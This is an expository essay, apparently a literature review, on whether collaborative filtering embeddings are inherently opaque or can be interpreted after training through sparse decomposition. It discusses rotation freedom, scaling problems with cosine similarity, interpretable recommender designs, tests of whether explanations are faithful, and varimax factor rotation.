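# Are collaborative filtering embeddings inherently opaque, or can sparse decomposition make them readable after training?

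## What recommender embeddings are and what it means to call them opaque

A recommender system selects the few items a person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, distinguish two broad ways of building one. Content filtering uses descriptions of the items. At the internet radio service Pandora, for example, a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the service uses those scores to match songs to listeners. Collaborative filtering instead uses patterns in who consumed what. If many buyers of one pair of boots also bought a certain coat, the system can recommend that coat to the next buyer of the boots, even though nothing in its data indicates that either item is something to wear.

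Collaborative filtering therefore works for any kind of goods. It is also generally more accurate than content filtering, except for new users and items, which have no records yet. But unlike Pandora's characteristics, which had names before anyone computed with them, the quantities inside most modern collaborative filtering systems are unnamed, and researchers disagree about whether people can name them afterwards.

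### Scoring a user and an item

A latent factor model represents every user and every item by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from records of what users consumed. Each position in the list is a dimension, and Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100 dimensions. In matrix factorization, the standard latent factor model, the score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings, calculated by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the products. Matrix factorization is named after the matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates this huge, mostly empty matrix by multiplying two thin ones, which hold the user embeddings and the item embeddings.

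In a model with two dimensions, a user might have the embedding (2, 0), item A (1, 0) and item B (0, 1). The score for A is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the score for B is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the system recommends A. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it doesn't reveal what the first dimension measures, and so what this user likes and item A has. Koren and colleagues explain the idea of such dimensions with two invented axes for films, one from serious to escapist and one from female-oriented to male-oriented, but nobody supplies such labels in a trained model.

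### Where the numbers come from

Some services collect ratings, which directly record what people like and dislike. More commonly, the training data are implicit feedback, meaning traces of behaviour such as purchases, clicks and video views. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) points out that these traces contain little evidence of what people dislike. According to *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021), the items a user never touched include both things the user does not want and things the system ought to recommend next. Recommender systems are usually trained by treating all untouched items as weak negatives and using only a sample of them, since there may be millions.

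The model in this dispute is an ordinary one of this kind. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, used about 9.1 million Amazon ratings of some 199,000 fashion products by 1.1 million people. They counted every rating, good or bad, as a positive interaction. Only 0.0042 per cent of the possible user–item pairs occur in the data. They gave each embedding 20 dimensions, a number they describe as arbitrary, and trained the model to score observed pairs above sampled unobserved pairs.

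Suppose that in one training step, the user in the small example bought A and the sampling procedure drew B as the non-purchase. The sigmoid function converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.88 for A, where the target is 1, and 0.5 for B, where the target is 0. Training shifts all three embeddings slightly to bring these values closer to their targets. With a step size of 0.1 and without the usual penalty on large numbers, the user moves from (2, 0) to about (2.012, −0.05), A to (1.024, 0) and B to (−0.1, 1). The scores become roughly 2.06 and −0.25. Training starts from random values and makes a very large number of these shifts to produce the finished embeddings.

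Training uses no product titles, pictures or categories. The Amazon data include two to eight categories for each product, but Alfasi and colleagues kept them out of the training. So any information about dresses in the 20 numbers for a dress comes from the behaviour of the people who bought it.

Two-tower models also score by dot product, but they compute the embeddings with neural networks. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) calls them the "workhorse" of industrial retrieval. In Netflix's version, the item network reads content features as well as item identifiers. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless considers pure collaborative filtering still fundamental to candidate retrieval, the first stage of recommendation. Pure collaborative filtering is also the cleaner test case, because any readable concepts found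 in a model that never received item descriptions cannot have come from them.

### The disputed claim

Researchers have doubted whether the dimensions mean anything since the method first succeeded. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that some might be "completely uninterpretable". Yet they plotted selected films along the first two dimensions of a model trained on Netflix ratings, and thought that anyone who knew the films could see "clear meaning" there. The first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. However, they interpreted only two dimensions, by eye, and already knew the films' reputations. Later writers mostly remained doubtful. *Explainable Recommendation*, a widely used survey by Zhang and Chen (2018), states that latent factors "do not possess intuitive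 meanings".

Alfasi and colleagues disagree, writing that their results suggest "the opacity of collaborative filtering embeddings is not fundamental", because meaningful structure can be "recovered post-hoc through hierarchical sparse decomposition". They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that encodes an embedding as a combination of a few features from a learned list and rebuilds the embedding from them. A feature is one unit of the SAE's code, together with its direction in embedding space. On the Amazon item embeddings, their SAE produced several features that respond mainly to women's clothing and shoes.

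By contrast, Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026) hold in *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* that recommenders that learn latent representations are "typically non-interpretable by design", so anyone who wants to follow the reasoning has to build a different kind of model.

Researchers who call embeddings inherently opaque may still think they can be made readable. Spišák and colleagues call the lack of transparency "inherent" to latent collaborative filtering, and then extract readable features from it with an SAE. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, describe user embeddings as "inherently dense and opaque" but argue that they contain a readable structure. These positions are consistent because "opaque" has at least three meanings here.

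### Three meanings of "opaque"

People often call embeddings opaque because a single dimension has no meaning. Nobody can say what the seventh number in a dress's embedding measures. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls the missing property decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation in the model has an intuitive explanation. He adds that models with anonymous inputs lack this property even if their arithmetic is simple. We should expect matrix factorization to lack it too, because one can rotate user and item embeddings together without changing any score. Alfasi and colleagues do not dispute this, and they open their paper by observing that individual dimensions rarely correspond to concepts people recognise.

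A much stronger complaint is that the space as a whole has no readable structure. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model comedies lie along the direction (1, 1), westerns along (1, −1) and documentaries along (−1, 1). A film with a large first number could be a comedy or a western, and one with a large second number could be a comedy or a documentary. Neither number identifies a genre on its own, but each genre has its own direction, so someone who knew the directions could read the space.

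Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon believe that a user's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of a few behavioural modes, for example seven parts "dog lover" to three parts "new parent". In their account, the modes lie along overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition, which lets a space hold more concepts than it has dimensions. Most earlier work on explanation did not address whether embeddings have this structure. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) complain that methods which explain individual outputs "leave the semantics of the latent embedding space opaque".

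A shopper or an auditor who calls a recommender opaque is more likely to mean that nobody can say why it recommended this item to this user. Matrix factorization can be opaque in this sense even though its calculation is completely open. With 20 dimensions, a patient person could work out any score by hand, which comes close to what Lipton calls simulatability, the ability of a human to step through the whole computation. But the result would be a statement such as "A scored 2 because 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2", and Zhang and Chen remark that it is hardly acceptable to tell users they are seeing an item only because its score was higher. Matrix factorization doesn't supply terms in which the sum would count as a reason.

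Pan and colleagues built a model that shows what such a reason could look like. It learns logical rules over items, and a film's score is the sum of the weights attached to the rules that a user's history satisfies, plus a constant. In their example, the model recommends *The Green Mile* to a user who had watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. One rule requires all three films and has a weight of 0.87. Another requires any one of four acclaimed dramas and has a weight of 0.72. These rules explain the recommendation directly because the model uses them to compute the score. On the three public datasets they tried, the model ranked held-out items somewhat better than matrix factorization did, though the datasets were small, the largest with about 12,000 users.

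A recommendation can be explained without readable concepts. The oldest collaborative filtering methods compared users or items directly, and Zhang and Chen note that recommendations from these methods are easy to explain by saying that people similar to you loved the item. The reason for a recommendation may also have little to do with taste. *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026), which is about explanations for item providers, lists popularity and the presence of influential users among the factors that determine how often a purely collaborative model recommends an item. A direction in embedding space that tracked popularity would be readable, and it might explain more recommendations than any genre.

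### What "fundamental" and "post hoc" commit each side to

Calling opacity fundamental means claiming that no analysis could make a finished model understandable, because the obstacle is the model's form rather than a lack of effort or tools. The only remedy would be to train a different model. Nobody in the dispute denies that interpretable alternatives exist. They include the rule-based model and matrix factorizations with constraints that keep the factors interpretable, like the one that *From latent factors to language* (2025) pairs with explanations in plain sentences. The disagreement is about the ordinary, unconstrained embeddings that companies already have. One well-supported counterexample would refute the claim that their opacity is fundamental, provided that it concerns the same meaning of "opaque". For example, finding a readable direction would not refute the narrower claim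 that individual dimensions are meaningless.

"Not fundamental" seems the more modest thesis, because it needs only some cases in which the structure is there. "Post hoc" makes it more demanding. In this literature, the term means that the recommender is already trained and its parameters stay fixed. Arviv and colleagues, for example, freeze the whole recommender while they train the SAE. The claim therefore requires that any structure the SAE finds was already in the embeddings. It would fail if the SAE, or the language model that names its features, had supplied that structure, even if the features looked convincing.

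*Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017) describes an older post hoc method. It trains predictors to estimate each number in a film's embedding from its genre, director, keywords and other metadata. It then replaces the real numbers with the estimates, leaves the user embeddings unchanged, and measures which pieces of metadata affect the resulting score. This can produce a usable explanation, for example, that *Star Trek* scored highly for a given person because it is science fiction and involves action in space. But the explanations are limited to the supplied metadata, so they cannot describe anything in an embedding that the metadata do not predict. An SAE, by contrast, learns its features without metadata, and people use descriptions only afterwards to name them. A match between a feature and a category is therefore evidence about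 the embedding in a way that a trained predictor's output is not.

The term "post hoc" also raises suspicion because of its wider use. In the literature on explanation, it usually describes an account that a second model produces after the first has made its decision. Zhang and Chen compare this to people who decide first and find their justification later. Lipton grants that such accounts can be useful but says they often fail to show how a model works, and Pan and colleagues object that they may not reflect the actual reasoning. Spišák and colleagues distinguish their features from post hoc justifications, arguing that the features allow inspection of the model's internal mechanics. This is a stronger claim than offering a plausible explanation of the output, and showing tidy features is not enough to support it.

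### Three questions for the evidence

The claim therefore involves three questions that can have different answers. Do the trained embeddings contain meaningful structure? Does the decomposition recover that structure without introducing spurious features or losing much of the embedding? Does the recommender use that structure?

The small example shows why the last of these is separate. Suppose we add an item C with the embedding (1, 5). For the user (2, 0) it scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2, the same as A. Even if the second dimension recorded every item's decade without error, and an SAE could find it and a person could name it, it would not affect what this user sees. Training is unlikely to leave a dimension that affects no user's scores, because the penalty on large numbers shrinks whatever does not help the predictions. A more realistic worry is structure that affects the scores only slightly.

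If the embedding space contains meaningful structure, it is not opaque as a whole, even if no SAE ever recovers that structure well and every individual dimension stays meaningless. Explaining a particular recommendation by features also requires that the features are real, were faithfully recovered, and affected the score.

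## The argument that latent factor models are opaque by nature

Critics of latent factor models make two different claims, sometimes in the same paper. Datta and colleagues call latent factors "largely uninterpreted" in their abstract, which could mean only that nobody has tried to interpret most of them yet. They call the factors "uninterpretable to humans" in their introduction, which means that any attempt to interpret them would fail.

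Loepp and Ziegler (2017) lean towards the milder claim in *On User Awareness in Model-based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. They describe matrix factorization as mostly a black box and attribute the difficulty of explaining it to its "statistical nature", but they also report that linking the factors to user-written tags revealed what the factors meant. Almutairi, Sidiropoulos and Yang (2021) go further in *Xpl-CF*, arguing that humans cannot directly interpret how a latent factor model decides, because compressing users and items into a few dimensions moves the model away from the record of who consumed what. Pan and colleagues' phrase "non-interpretable by design" is stronger still.

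Only the stronger claim, that nobody can read the factors, contradicts Alfasi and colleagues. Years of failed attempts don't prove that claim. The best argument for it comes from the algebra of the dot product.

### Rotation freedom

If the rows of a matrix U are the user embeddings and the rows of a matrix V are the item embeddings, the scores are the entries of UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix R with inverse transpose R⁻ᵀ, replacing U with UR and V with VR⁻ᵀ changes the embeddings but not the scores, because UR(VR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = URR⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ. Every user therefore gets the same recommendations.

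*Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) assumes that people's choices come from one true set of user and item embeddings, and examines how well training can find it. Even under this assumption, transformed versions of these embeddings can predict exactly the same choices, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them from the true ones.

Training usually removes part of this freedom with an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of all the numbers in the embeddings to the quantity that training minimises. In the small example, the user (2, 0) and item A (1, 0) give a score of 2, and their squares add up to 5. Changing the user to (4, 0) and item A to (0.5, 0) keeps the score but raises the sum to 16.25. Setting both to about (1.41, 0) also keeps the score and lowers the sum to 4. The penalty therefore determines how the size of a score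 is divided between user and item, but it does not determine any direction, because rotating the embeddings does not change the sum of their squares. This remaining freedom is called rotation freedom. Sankagiri and colleagues use a different penalty, on imbalance between the two sets of embeddings, and it also leaves the true embeddings identifiable only up to a rotation or a mirror image.

Rotation changes what the dimensions mean. Suppose that in the small example the first dimension measures comedy and the second measures westerns, so A is a comedy, B is a western, and the user likes only comedies. Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves the user from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41), A from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and B from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). A still scores 1.41 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 2, and B still scores −1.41 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 0. But the first dimension now measures comedy minus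 westerns, and the second measures comedy plus westerns. The comedy and the western therefore have the same value on the second dimension, and the user has equal values on both dimensions despite having no interest in westerns.

Training does not favour a rotation whose dimensions are easy to interpret. If the starting values are random and favour no direction, plain gradient descent is as likely to finish at one rotation as at any other, and a rotation in 20 dimensions has 190 independent angles. What the seventh number measures therefore depends on chance in a particular training run. Koren and colleagues' two readable film dimensions are consistent with this, since an axis can happen to line up with something people recognise. An analyst can also choose a rotation afterwards, for instance the one whose first dimension accounts for as much of the variation as possible. That makes the numbers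 reproducible, but only through a convention that does not affect the recommendations.

The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE also picks out certain directions in the space, and the scores do not determine which ones. Its designer has to supply the criterion for choosing them, so a sceptic can say that the features belong to the SAE and not to the recommender.

The argument for inherent opacity goes too far, because a rotation turns the whole cloud of items rigidly and preserves the distances between them. Clusters stay intact, and if the comedies lay along one line before, they still do, though the line points in a different direction. Rotation freedom rules out meaning in the individual dimensions, but it doesn't rule out structure such as these lines and clusters. Whether a preference for sparse codes can find such lines is a separate mathematical question.

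### When even the angles are arbitrary

The defence just given works only if rotation is the only way to change the embeddings without changing the model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that some models allow other changes too. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two items are, is the dot product of their embeddings divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rotating the space does not affect it, but stretching the space along one dimension can.

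The same recommender can make two items look unrelated, nearly alike or nearly opposite, depending on how its embeddings are scaled. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we multiply every item's first number by 3 and divide every user's first number by 3, the scores stay the same, but the items move to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their similarity rises to 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first numbers by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the scores again stay the same, but the similarity is −0.8.

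Whether training allows one learned matrix to be stretched while the other is shrunk to compensate depends on the penalty. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. The first penalises the size of the two matrices' product. It is equivalent to hiding random parts of the input during training, and in earlier experiments, models trained with it predicted held-out data better. But it cannot prevent this rescaling, which leaves the product unchanged. The second is the usual L2 penalty on the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, which makes the solution unique up to rotation.

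Under the first penalty, when a model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretch makes the similarity between every pair of different items exactly zero. Another makes the similarity between two users depend only on their raw histories, not on anything the model learned. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable ways of stretching the same solution gave vastly different item similarities. The researchers claim only that the separate penalty gives a single answer, and they leave open how well that answer matches what people mean by "similar".

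*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not from the measure. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, the space generally can't be stretched, because stretching would push items off the unit sphere. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training is too late, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

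Bouhsine's proof misses a special case. Multiplying the first coordinates of four items at (±0.71, ±0.71) by 1.22 and their second coordinates by 0.71 keeps the items on the unit circle but changes the angles between them. This cannot happen in a real catalogue, which has thousands of items pointing in many directions, so the conclusion is sound in practice.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bouhsine concedes the problem for recommenders trained on plain dot products, including two-tower models without normalisation. Normalising doesn't remove the freedom to rotate the embeddings, because a sphere looks the same from every side. Sankagiri and colleagues identify another way angles can shift. If training only compares items with each other, adding the same vector to every item embedding leaves the comparisons unchanged, because it shifts all of a user's scores by the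 same amount.

Interpreting an embedding space therefore requires knowing how it was trained. Separate L2 penalties in a matrix factorization determine the angles between embeddings, but in a model that permits stretching, the angles may be arbitrary. Stretching also affects an SAE, because it learns by reducing squared errors in the reconstructed embeddings, and errors along a stretched dimension count for more. Two recommenders that behave identically could thus yield different features.

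### Patterns of consumption need not be concepts

Even if the angles between embeddings are reliable, the factors might still summarise something that people have no word for. Steck and colleagues give the exact solution for matrix factorization with separate penalties. It consists of the directions in which the consumption records vary most, each scaled by how much the records vary along it, and it uses no information about what the items are.

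The largest variation in the data often reflects how much people consume. In *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders*, Srisoparp and Ponnoprat (2026) try to extract topics (weighted lists of related items) from counts of how many users consumed each pair of items. A popular item co-occurs with many others, so it tends to appear near the top of many topics. Very active users also distort the counts, because someone with 10 purchases contributes 45 pairs and someone with 1,000 contributes 499,500. Srisoparp and Ponnoprat have to scale down both effects before the topics become distinct.

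Other regularities come from who the consumers are and when they arrived. People who joined a film service in the same year will have many of that year's releases in common, whatever the genre. Parents of small children may buy picture books, stain remover and earplugs. A factor that captured either pattern would be useful for recommending but match no category in the catalogue. De Pauw, Ruymbeek and Goethals (2022), in *Modelling Users with Item Metadata for Explainable and Interactive Recommendation*, raise the same difficulty about explanations such as "Event A is recommended because you liked event B". The reader learns that the two events are similar, but can't tell whether they resemble each other or merely attract the same people.

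This argument is weaker than the algebraic one because it shows only that factors need not match existing concepts. Most catalogues have no category for "bought by new parents", but the idea is easy to understand once someone points it out. One has to inspect the factors to find out how many are like this and how many would mean nothing to anyone.

### Explanations that the model does not follow

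A sceptic can accept that readable directions exist and still doubt that they explain anything. De Pauw and colleagues share Pan and colleagues' worry that a post hoc explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) repeat co-author Noam Koenigstein's warning that explanations can seem plausible "while failing to reveal the true reasoning behind recommendations". They complain that researchers in the field have mostly studied whether explanations persuade and satisfy people.

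The clearest failures come from systems that learn to write explanations by imitating customer reviews. *FIRE* (2025) collects some of their output. One system's explanation for a recommendation is a statement about not being a big fan of Mel Gibson, and another's is a statement of belief in the power of the human spirit. These sentences are fluent but unrelated to how the recommender computed its score.

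Subtler failures show up only in a test. Barkan and colleagues trained a matrix factorization model on Yahoo! Music data and used ten methods to identify the items in a user's history responsible for the top recommendation. They then deleted those items from the history and ran the recommender again. If a method had identified the real causes, the recommendation should drop in the ranking. One method selects the items most similar to the recommended one, which is the basis of the "because you liked" message. When four items chosen this way were deleted, the recommendation was still in the top five for 59 per cent of users. The figure was 46 per cent for Barkan and colleagues' own method and 75 per cent for an adaptation of SHAP, a widely used explanation technique.

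On the MovieLens film data, the methods barely differed because they all mostly failed. Even with the best method, deleting four films left the recommendation in the top five for 91 per cent of users. Matrix factorization spreads the evidence for a recommendation across the user's whole history, so a short list of reasons may be unfaithful even when every item on it contributed.

All of this also applies to an SAE's features, but they are tied more closely to the model because the SAE has to reconstruct the embeddings from them. Software that imitates reviews can do so without using the embeddings. How closely the features are tied to the model has to be measured.

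### Building the meaning in

People who find these arguments convincing usually recommend training a different model. The mildest change is to forbid negative numbers. In the small example, this rules out rotation, because rotating A (1, 0) and B (0, 1) by less than a full turn gives at least one of them a negative number. The two dimensions can then only be rescaled or swapped. But this works only because A and B each lie exactly on an axis. If every item and user had a fair amount of both dimensions, a small rotation would keep all the numbers positive.

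Srisoparp and Ponnoprat turn this observation into a theorem. They study linear autoencoders, which hold one weight for every pair of items and score an item by adding up its weights from the items in the user's history. Despite the name, these models have no hidden code. If the behaviour comes from non-negative factors and each topic has an anchor, an item that belongs only to that topic, then the weights of an ideally trained recommender determine the topics, except for their order and scale. With real data the recovered topics are approximate, and the error grows with the noise in the counts.

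On six public datasets, their method produced better topics than every dedicated topic model they tried, and its recommendations were competitive with those of the best tuned recommender. In principle this counts against the claim of inherent opacity, because the method extracts the topics from the trained weights without further training. But the best results come from a recommender they built for the purpose, with popular items and active users already scaled down. The theorem also covers only data that have anchors.

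Almutairi and colleagues constrain the relations between embeddings rather than the individual dimensions. Their model pushes each user's embedding towards a weighted sum of a few item embeddings, with no negative weights, and each item's embedding towards a similar sum of user embeddings. These relations hold under any rotation applied to users and items together, because the weights don't change. For one user whose ratings showed a taste for action films and thrillers, the films that explained a prediction for *Get Shorty* included *Alphaville*, *Showgirls* and *Bloodsport 2*. Anyone can look up these titles, but it is far from obvious what they have in common.

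The listed ratings do seem to affect the model's predictions. When Almutairi and colleagues deleted each user's 20 highest-weighted ratings and trained an ordinary factorization on the rest, its typical error on MovieLens ratings rose from 0.923 to 0.976. Deleting 20 ratings at random raised it only to 0.952.

TEASER, the model of De Pauw and colleagues, builds in meaning most directly, by replacing learned item embeddings with the item's tags, each marked 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The model learns only how to translate a user's history into an affinity for each tag, and an item's score is the sum of the user's affinities for its tags. An explanation such as "37 per cent of this score comes from your liking for outdoor activities" therefore reports the arithmetic. A user who is tired of the outdoors can lower their affinity for that tag and get new recommendations at once.

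The affinities still come from behaviour. Someone who attends an event in Brussels may gain an affinity for neighbouring towns if other people who attend events in Brussels also attend events in those towns. De Pauw and colleagues chose tags partly because a model with named parts can still have too many weights for a person to take in. EASE, the best-known linear autoencoder, links only named items, but it has about 429 million weights for the 20,720 films in their data.

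### What interpretability costs in accuracy

De Pauw and colleagues measured the loss in ranking quality on three datasets. The figures below are nDCG@100 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when items the user later consumed appear nearer the top of the first hundred recommendations.

| Data | Matrix factorization | Matrix factorization with tags as item embeddings | TEASER | EASE | TEASER and EASE combined |
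|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.406 | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.422 | 0.387 |
| Amazon video games | 0.157 | 0.034 | 0.095 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| Belgian cultural events | 0.337 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.329 | 0.326 |

The comparison between the first two columns is the most informative, because both models learn user embeddings in the same way and differ in whether the item embeddings are learned or consist of tags. Using tags reduced accuracy by between a third and almost four fifths. This is some of the best evidence for the statistical argument, since the learned embeddings evidently contained a great deal of information that thousands of tags for genres, directors, brands and keywords did not.

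What they held may still have been meaningful. De Pauw and colleagues attribute much of the loss to poor metadata. TEASER can't distinguish two items with the same incomplete tags, however differently people treat them. Multiplying TEASER's scores by those of EASE recovered most of the accuracy, but the explanations then cover only TEASER's part of the decision.

Looser constraints reduce accuracy much less. Almutairi and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary factorization on film ratings and on investors' shareholdings, using 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. Their model had the lower root mean square error in five of the six comparisons, though one of those five was nearly a tie. An older explainable factorization, which pulls users towards items that similar users have rated, was less accurate than the ordinary one on the film data at all three sizes. The accuracy lost to interpretability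 therefore depends on how much the constraint restricts the model, and tying every item to a catalogue's tags restricts it a lot.

### Do people recognise a faithful explanation?

Another way to build meaning in is to describe each user as a mixture of a few typical users. The constrained factorization in *From latent factors to language* uses five user types. Each type has a predicted rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and each real user has five non-negative weights that add up to 1. If a user is 70 per cent a type that would give a film 5 and 30 per cent a type that would give it 3, the predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. Most rotations would push some of these weights or ratings outside their permitted ranges.

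The types have no names until somebody supplies them, so even in a model that is interpretable by design, much of the interpreting happens afterwards. Manderlier, Lecron and their co-authors gave a large language model each type's predicted ratings along with the titles and genres of the films. It generated the names Epic Enthusiast, Thought Provoker, Nostalgic Visionary, Thrill Seeker and Dark Explorer. They had instructed it to make the descriptions explicit and different from one another, which partly explains the neat contrasts between them.

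They then tested explanations on students and staff of their French-speaking university. In the first phase, 440 people each rated 10 films from a pool of 100, and these ratings were added to training data from some 135,000 MovieLens users. In the second phase, 326 of them each evaluated three personal recommendations, 978 in total. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one that the language model had written from the user types, from films the participant had liked, or from both. Only explanations based on user types alone are faithful to the model, which computes its scores from those types and does not compare the recommended film with films the participant had liked.

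Participants nevertheless found the explanations based on their favourites more transparent, rating them higher for showing both why the film was recommended and how the system works. Some complained that the explanations based on user types were so vague that they could apply to any film or user. Participants were less satisfied with explanations that combined the two sources than with either kind alone. All these differences were small, and no kind of explanation made a detectable difference to how much people liked the recommended film.

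The study gives the methodological argument some support, because people preferred the less faithful account and believed it showed them more of the system. But the prompt for the faithful explanations included instructions to leave out the user types' weights and stick to broad trends. Participants therefore never saw a sentence like "you are 70 per cent a Thrill Seeker", and the vagueness they disliked may have come from those instructions.

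The study did not compare the model's accuracy with that of an unconstrained factorization. Among the constrained models, using five user types instead of three raised the typical error on held-out ratings slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85, and using ten raised it to 0.89. The researchers chose five because they wanted types that were distinct but few enough to describe.

### Reading an ordinary factorization from outside

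Long before anyone applied SAEs to recommenders, Datta and colleagues tried to interpret a factorization that had no such constraints. Their method, Latent Factor Interpretation, estimates item embeddings from metadata. Rotation freedom doesn't prevent this, because the predictors learn the embedding values for whichever rotation training reaches, and nobody has to say what any single value means.

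Datta and colleagues call the recommender with estimated item embeddings a shadow model, and they designed it to answer the charge of unfaithfulness. The rest of the model is unchanged, so only the estimated embeddings can make its ratings differ from the original's, and that difference can be measured. To explain a recommendation, they replace one piece of the film's metadata at a time with a value drawn at random from the other films and record the average change in the predicted rating, in stars.

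Datta and colleagues applied this method to a factorization of 20 million MovieLens ratings, using metadata from the film database IMDb and from a catalogue of storytelling conventions. Decision trees predicted the embeddings better than linear formulas did, and the most accurate shadow model approximated a factorization with 50 dimensions. Usually only a few features had much influence on a given rating. However, the test used favourable films, because they had removed those with little or no metadata.

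The method was tested on simulated users, with no user study. Their ratings followed known preferences for certain metadata, and the test was whether the method could recover those preferences from a factorization trained on the ratings alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.75 in the easiest setting, compared with 0.51 for partly scrambled preferences and 0 for random ones. With more kinds of user, it fell to 0.22, barely above the 0.19 for partly scrambled preferences. The method recovered the preferences perfectly when they were written into the embeddings by hand instead of learned in training, so some of the shortfall may be because the recommender had not fully learned what its users liked.

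These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that unconstrained factors are uninterpretable, because metadata not used in the factorization could predict its embeddings well enough to imitate its ratings. The results don't show how much of the information in an embedding goes beyond the metadata, but the losses in De Pauw and colleagues' experiments suggest that a lot of it can.

Some evidence also suggests that people can navigate a factor space without metadata. Loepp and Ziegler describe a system, trained only on ratings, that flattens the space into a map, shows a few sample films in each area, and raises hills where the user's predicted preferences are strongest. In a small study with 32 participants, people did particularly well at loosely defined searches and seemed to know where to look for films suitable for children. They used positions and example films to interpret the space,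 without named dimensions.

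## When sparsity can single out meaningful directions

Rotating the embeddings leaves every score unchanged, but it can change how many of the numbers in an embedding are zero. In the small example, item A is at (1, 0) and item B is at (0, 1), so each item's numbers, ignoring minus signs, add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, A is at (0.71, 0.71), B is at (−0.71, 0.71), and both totals are about 1.41. Even a 10-degree rotation raises them to about 1.16. The L2 penalty is the same for all these positions, but choosing the rotation with the smallest totals recovers the original axes, which measure comedy and westerns. The only other rotations with totals of 1 are quarter and half turns, which swap the dimensions or reverse their signs.

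The scores do not single out any set of axes, but the arrangement of the items may. If such axes exist, searching for a sparse code, in which most of the numbers are zero, can find them.

### An old dispute about rotation

Psychologists and statisticians argued about this long before recommender systems existed. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone rotated the factors behind a data set until as many of their entries as possible were zero. Statisticians objected that every rotation fits the data equally well, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved this for Gaussian (bell-curve) factors. Textbooks have repeated the objection ever since, but they also report that rotated factors are easier to interpret.

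The most popular way to choose a rotation is varimax, which maximises the variance of the squared numbers within each dimension. In the small example, the squares on each original axis are 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25 per dimension and 0.5 across both. After the 45-degree rotation, every square is 0.5 and the variance is zero. Varimax therefore selects the same axes as the preference for small totals.

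Neither method works on a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Suppose a catalogue has thousands of items, and both numbers in each embedding come independently from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average sum of the two absolute values is about 1.6 however we turn the cloud, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one angle over another. A computer would still return the angle that best fits the random irregularities of that particular sample. Thurstone wrote that a figure like this "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

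Rohe and Zeng's reply to the statisticians rests on a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell. If the factors are independent of each other, the Gaussian is the only distribution that looks the same from every angle, so any other distribution has special axes. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds these axes, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Any factor that is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases is sparse enough to have such tails, such as a taste for westerns that only one user in ten has.

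Thurstone's own check was to plot every pair of dimensions and look for streaks of points running out from the centre. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain, and varimax lined them up with the axes. Checking 20-dimensional embeddings this way would take 190 plots.

Independence is the harder condition to meet in a recommender, since people who like horror films often also like thrillers. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, develop methods for trained embedding spaces that can handle some dependence between concepts, but stress that reliable discovery requires strict conditions. Heavy tails can also become less heavy as the data grow. Han and Zhang (2022), in their *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, analyze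 when varimax still works in this case and when it fails, but leave the exact boundary open.

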